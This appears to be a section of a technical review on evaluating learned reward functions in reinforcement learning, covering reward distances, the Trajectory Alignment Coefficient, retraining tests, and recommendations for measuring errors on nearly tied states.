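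In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. For the simulated arm in Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the exact distance is 0. They estimated a distance of 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but sampling errors of this size would hide a change in the order of two states with nearly equal rewards.

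### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC and STARC distances from the truth require the true reward, which only a benchmark's designer has. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure that uses a person's comparisons instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is a version of Kendall's correlation that allows for ties:

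TAC = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the learned reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's answers.

The person can compare gambles as well as single trajectories. In one example, a reward function gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. If so, the reward function misorders one of the six pairs formed by the three outcomes and the gamble, and the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

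Gambles also let the TAC detect wrong gap sizes. In the flat, a gamble that gives a one-in-five chance of the study and otherwise the hall has a true value of 0.2, which is higher than the kitchen's. The learned reward that values the kitchen at 0.6 ranks the kitchen above the gamble, so its TAC falls from 1 to 0.67 once the comparisons include the gamble.

The TAC has two weaknesses when states are nearly tied. If the person calls the kitchen and the hall equal, the true reward and the swapped reward both score 2/√6, or 0.82, while a reward that wrongly gives the two rooms the same value scores 1. If the person never answers "equal" and the learned reward has no ties, the TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the limit on accuracy also limits the TAC. On single Bradley–Terry answers about the flat, the true reward would score only 0.31 on average.

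Muslimani and colleagues found that, in a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. That supports using a short ranking to compare whole reward functions, but 12 trajectories may not include any pair whose rewards differ only slightly.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether seeing the TAC helps practitioners tune the eight reward weights of a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the practitioners had seen the TAC and 20 per cent when they had not (p = 0.042). The groups contained only six and five people.

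The same paper turns the TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC, by averaging

y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

over the labels. Here G₁ and G₂ are the learned returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person chose the first and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the score responds to their difference. As α grows without limit, the paper proves, label errors do not change the best reward function as long as each pair's labels are right more than half the time. This includes close pairs with many errors, such as the kitchen and the hall.

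The theorem concerns the average over unlimited labels, so finding out which of those rooms is better still takes 1,080 answers. Soft-TAC also does not recover the size of the gap. For this pair alone, its expected value is 0.05·tanh(αΔ̂), where Δ̂ is the fitted gap, and this keeps rising as Δ̂ grows. Maximum likelihood would fit a gap of 0.1.

In experiments with human labels on the lunar lander, Soft-TAC had a 70 per cent success rate and the usual cross-entropy loss had 50 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29). In a racing simulator, with labels based on lap times, Soft-TAC produced clearly faster driving, with average laps of 270.7 seconds instead of 277.7. Neither experiment separately tested pairs whose rewards are close.

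### Training a second agent

The true return of a policy trained on the learned reward measures what a user ultimately cares about. But the return may be low only because training failed, for instance because small differences between scores slowed it down. Gleave and colleagues point out that it may also be high only because errors in the learned reward did not matter in that environment. For example, the swapped reward does no harm until someone locks the study.

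It also matters which agent earns the return. Many methods train an agent while they learn the reward, and take the segments for later questions from that agent's behaviour. A *relearning test* freezes the finished reward and trains a new agent on it from scratch. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues used an adversarial method to learn two rewards from expert demonstrations. The agents trained alongside these rewards earned returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the same two rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7.

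McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures when learning from comparisons. A program labelled the comparisons, with Bradley–Terry noise. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training between rounds improved the first agent but made the new agents worse.

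The likely reason is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good segments. In an example dataset from 8 million steps, the comparisons were concentrated among high-reward behaviour, while the dataset from 1 million steps covered the whole range. A new agent starts out behaving badly, and the 8-million-step dataset contains little information about bad behaviour. An experimenter who collects only near ties between good behaviours could create the same problem.

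Their second task had two rooms joined by a small doorway, with reward for staying in the inside room. The first agent rarely visited the outside room, so the comparisons gave little information about the reward there. When a single neural network represented the reward, some new agents did much better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, getting almost no reward. All the new agents in the 20 runs did at least as well as the first when the reward was the average of five networks. Averaging reduced the accidental high values that single networks gave to unfamiliar states. The longer training that caused problems on HalfCheetah made no significant difference in these small environments.

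Later results are mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) retrained agents on frozen rewards for Walker and Quadruped. On Walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than those trained alongside the reward. On Quadruped, rewards learned with the paper's method produced better new agents in some settings, while standard rewards gave inconsistent results.

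In their 2026 experiments, Muslimani and colleagues learned rewards from a fixed set of human ratings before training agents. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents averaged 991 with rewards learned using the cross-entropy loss and 1,011 with those learned using Soft-TAC, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. Some of the shortfall may come from raters who valued something other than the programmed reward.

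### Why low error does not ensure low regret

A learned reward can predict held-out comparisons as well as the true reward does and still produce a bad policy. In the grid with two docks, this happens when two features are perfectly correlated in the training cells. The learned reward achieves the best possible accuracy and loss on comparisons between those cells, but the robot goes to the wrong dock.

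Rare states can cause the same failure without any ambiguity in the data. Suppose the flat also has an attic with a true reward of 0, which appears in one comparison in 1,000, and the learner values it at 2. This error lowers the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but a robot trained on the learned reward goes to the attic and stays there, giving up the reward of 10 it could have earned in the study. Training on a million comparisons from the same source would correct the error, because about a thousand of them would include the attic. But the error would barely affect the accuracy on a test set drawn in the same way, whatever its size. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that a test set is evidence about the reward only on its own distribution of data, and that optimising a policy changes the distribution.

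Small errors on common states can also cause large losses. In the corridor, an error of 0.02 a step led to a loss of 1. A bound on the average error therefore limits regret only if there is also a bound on how often the policy will visit the states with errors.

### What a study of small gaps should report

The most useful single result is how often the learned reward puts pairs in the true order, broken down by the size of the true reward gap. Overall accuracy hides errors on close pairs. If 5 per cent of the pairs are near ties, a learner that guesses on those and gets all the others right scores 97.5 per cent on average. When only human answers are available, the accuracy for each group of pairs should be reported with the number of answers and an estimate of the highest accuracy that noise in the answers allows.

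Checking only the order of the rewards would not reveal that the kitchen was wrongly valued at 0.6, so the study should also report the error in the fitted gaps as a fraction of the true gaps. Real people's true gaps are unknown, but their choices between gambles can partly substitute for this measure. The TAC can summarise these choices if the study lists ties separately.

A reward distance is worth reporting both over all plausible moves and over only the moves among the nearly tied states. For the swapped reward, the first EPIC distance is 0.09, because the reward is broadly right, and the second is 1, because it ranks the close pair in the wrong order. In large environments, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it shows how much of an estimate is sampling noise.

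Finally, the experiment should train new agents on the frozen reward, both in the original environment and in one where the nearly tied options are the best available, as they are when the study is locked. Their returns should be scaled against those of agents trained on the true reward and on a reward of zero everywhere, as in the check Shin and colleagues used on offline datasets. The altered environment is essential because an agent that never has to choose between the close options earns the same return whether or not the learned reward distinguishes them.
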